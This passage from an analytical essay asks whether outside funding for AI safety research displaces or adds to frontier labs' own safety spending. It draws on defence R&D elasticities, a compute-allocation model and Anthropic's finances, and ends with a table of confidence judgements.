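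Outside evaluations can also create work for a lab. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them about as much access as its internal risk teams have. They will check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of computing used for safety. Company staff will have to prepare data, answer questions and fix what the evaluators find. If donors pay the evaluators, the company might also assign fewer people to its own risk assessments. Anthropic has agreed to the extra work in a documented plan, but the plan is too new to show whether that work will outweigh any cut in the company's own assessments.

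Labs accept some demands more readily than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public that the company will bring in evaluators whatever its competitors do, but will slow down its development only if the whole industry does. Tallinn's prize for inspections between labs, covering risks such as AI systems escaping their test environments, will show whether money can persuade companies to accept a more intrusive demand. The top prize of $20 million is about 0.015 per cent of the $131 billion that Anthropic holds, so the company is likely to care more about its reputation than about the cash.

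### Work that improves the product

A lab will usually pay for safety work that also makes its product better. Anthropic, for example, tested an automated check on its code against past failures of its Claude chatbot. The check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind those failures, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fewer failures mean happier customers, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to fund this kind of work. Outside funding for it would probably displace most of what Anthropic would have spent itself.

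A company has less reason to pay for work that mostly benefits other people. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's fund has made grants for work on the risk that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. Most of the potential victims of an attack would not be customers of any AI company, and customers would hardly notice that a model had become less useful to terrorists. Outside money for such work should therefore displace little company spending. It could still displace some, because fear of lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity gives companies reasons to protect people who aren't their customers.

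The same distinction matters when a regulator makes a lab do more safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing between customers, safety research and research on more capable systems. If the extra computing for safety comes from customers, more capable systems arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but also delays the benefits to customers. Taking it from customers sacrifices less when they would benefit enough from development finishing sooner.

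Shifting computing from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one version of the model and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. Both results depend on the assumed starting risk and on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody knows. Gan also finds that promising a fixed share of computing to safety in advance has little downside, unless safety work itself speeds up capability research. A dollar that a lab adds to safety is therefore worth less if the work also brings dangerous systems closer, and displacement rates do not measure this effect.

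### Why the defence estimate does not transfer

In the defence study by Moretti and colleagues, a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led companies to spend 5 to 6 per cent more of their own money. Suppose that governments spend $100 million a year on AI safety and companies spend $1 billion. Another $10 million of public money is a 10 per cent rise, so the same elasticity implies $50 million to $60 million more from companies. The prediction per public dollar is

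elasticity × company spending / public spending = 0.5 × 1,000 / 100 = $5

with an elasticity of 0.5, or $6 with 0.6. The ratio of 10 to 1 does most of the work, as other hypothetical totals show.

| Public spending | Company spending | Predicted company response to $10 million more public money |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | $1,000m | $100m to $120m |
| $100m | $1,000m | $50m to $60m |
| $1,000m | $1,000m | $5m to $6m |
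| $100m | $200m | $10m to $12m |
| $100m | $5,000m | $250m to $300m |

By this reasoning, a government that had spent less on safety in the past would get a bigger response to its next $10 million, even if the companies were the same. The predicted response also depends on which funders are counted. If "outside funding" means the $566 million that AI safety's main funders gave in 2025, another $10 million is a rise of only 1.8 per cent, and the predicted response from the same companies to the same grant falls to between $9 million and $11 million.

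Estimates in dollars avoid this problem, but they differ. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of 25 cents in company spending per federal dollar would imply $2.5 million more from companies. The many studies of subsidies to individual companies would imply roughly no change, and Wallsten's study of small American companies would imply $10 million less.

A more basic objection is that Moretti and colleagues measured government-funded research carried out by companies. A government research contract can pay for equipment and staff that the company then uses on its own projects, and it may lead to later orders. But most public and philanthropic money for AI safety goes to universities, non-profits and government institutes. A $10 million grant to a university would not count as government-funded company research, so the elasticity cannot be used to predict its effect, even if it held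 exactly for AI companies.

Leading AI companies also have plenty of cash. Mowshowitz reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the company has raised $141 billion, still holds $131 billion, and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. By contrast, the energy start-ups Howell studied often could not have built a prototype without a grant. Individual safety projects can be cheap, too. In an experiment described by The Next Web, nine AI agents used about $18,000 of computing to close 97 per cent of the performance gap on a safety research problem, whereas two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. Anthropic could run more than 500 such experiments for $10 million, which it can easily afford without a grant.

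Labs may be shorter of computing power than of cash. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion worth of computing, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need more. If computing is scarcer, a lab's safety team competes with its other teams for chips, and outside grants to universities do not give the team any. To do more safety research, the lab would have to reassign computing it already had.

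The defence study also compared yearly totals in industries whose budgets usually change slowly, whereas Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year. If its safety spending grew at the same pace, it would rise by 5 per cent in about 13 days, so a yearly comparison could not detect a response of that size to outside funding. A lab that changes its budget within months could also respond to an outside grant before the money arrived, or respond and then reverse the change within the same year.

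As in defence research, higher pay could look like crowding in. If competition from outside funders raised safety researchers' pay by 5 per cent, a lab's spending on their pay would rise by the lower end of the defence prediction, even if it employed the same number of them. In the short run, the supply of safety researchers limits how much research any funder can buy, though AI agents may ease the shortage.

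If outside funding saves labs money, they may spend it on building more capable systems, since they are racing each other. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders' view that this race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

### Which estimates survive

The evidence from other industries still seems useful for judging the direction of some effects in AI, but the size of almost none. Each percentage below is a judgement of the chance that the statement is true, based on that evidence and what is known about AI companies.

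| Statement about labs' own safety spending | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Companies do not add $5 or more for each outside dollar | 97% |
| Paying for tests or tools that a lab needs for its products reduces it | 75% |
| Training safety researchers increases it | 70% |
| Evaluations that a lab must answer increase it on balance | 65% |
| Published papers and methods change it by less than 10 cents per dollar | 60% |
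| For outside safety funding as a whole, the displacement rate is between −0.25 and 0.25 | 60% |

The range for outside funding as a whole is centred on zero because some of the likely effects would raise labs' own spending on safety research, others would lower it, and most are indirect. A direct grant to a rich company could easily have a displacement rate close to 1, but a grant to a university saves a lab money only if the university produces something the lab would otherwise have paid for. Crowding in is also limited, because a lab that can already afford more safety research needs some other reason to do it, such as a good candidate to hire or a problem found by an evaluator that the lab has to fix.

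The evidence for training is stronger than the evidence for evaluations, because Arora and colleagues measured how companies responded to more doctorates, and companies at the technological frontier responded most. Their figures still should not be converted into dollars for AI safety, because they cover all kinds of corporate research and a lab can assign a new graduate to either safety or capability work. If a lab hires ten researchers from a training programme and assigns seven to capability work, its research grows by ten people but its safety research by only three.

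Regular figures from the companies would help narrow these ranges. If labs published quarterly figures on the computing and staff time they devoted to each safety topic, economists could compare topics that had just received a large outside grant with similar topics that had not, as Babina and colleagues did for university researchers after federal cuts. Anthropic's single week of data is a start, but it combines all safety topics and has no earlier week for comparison.
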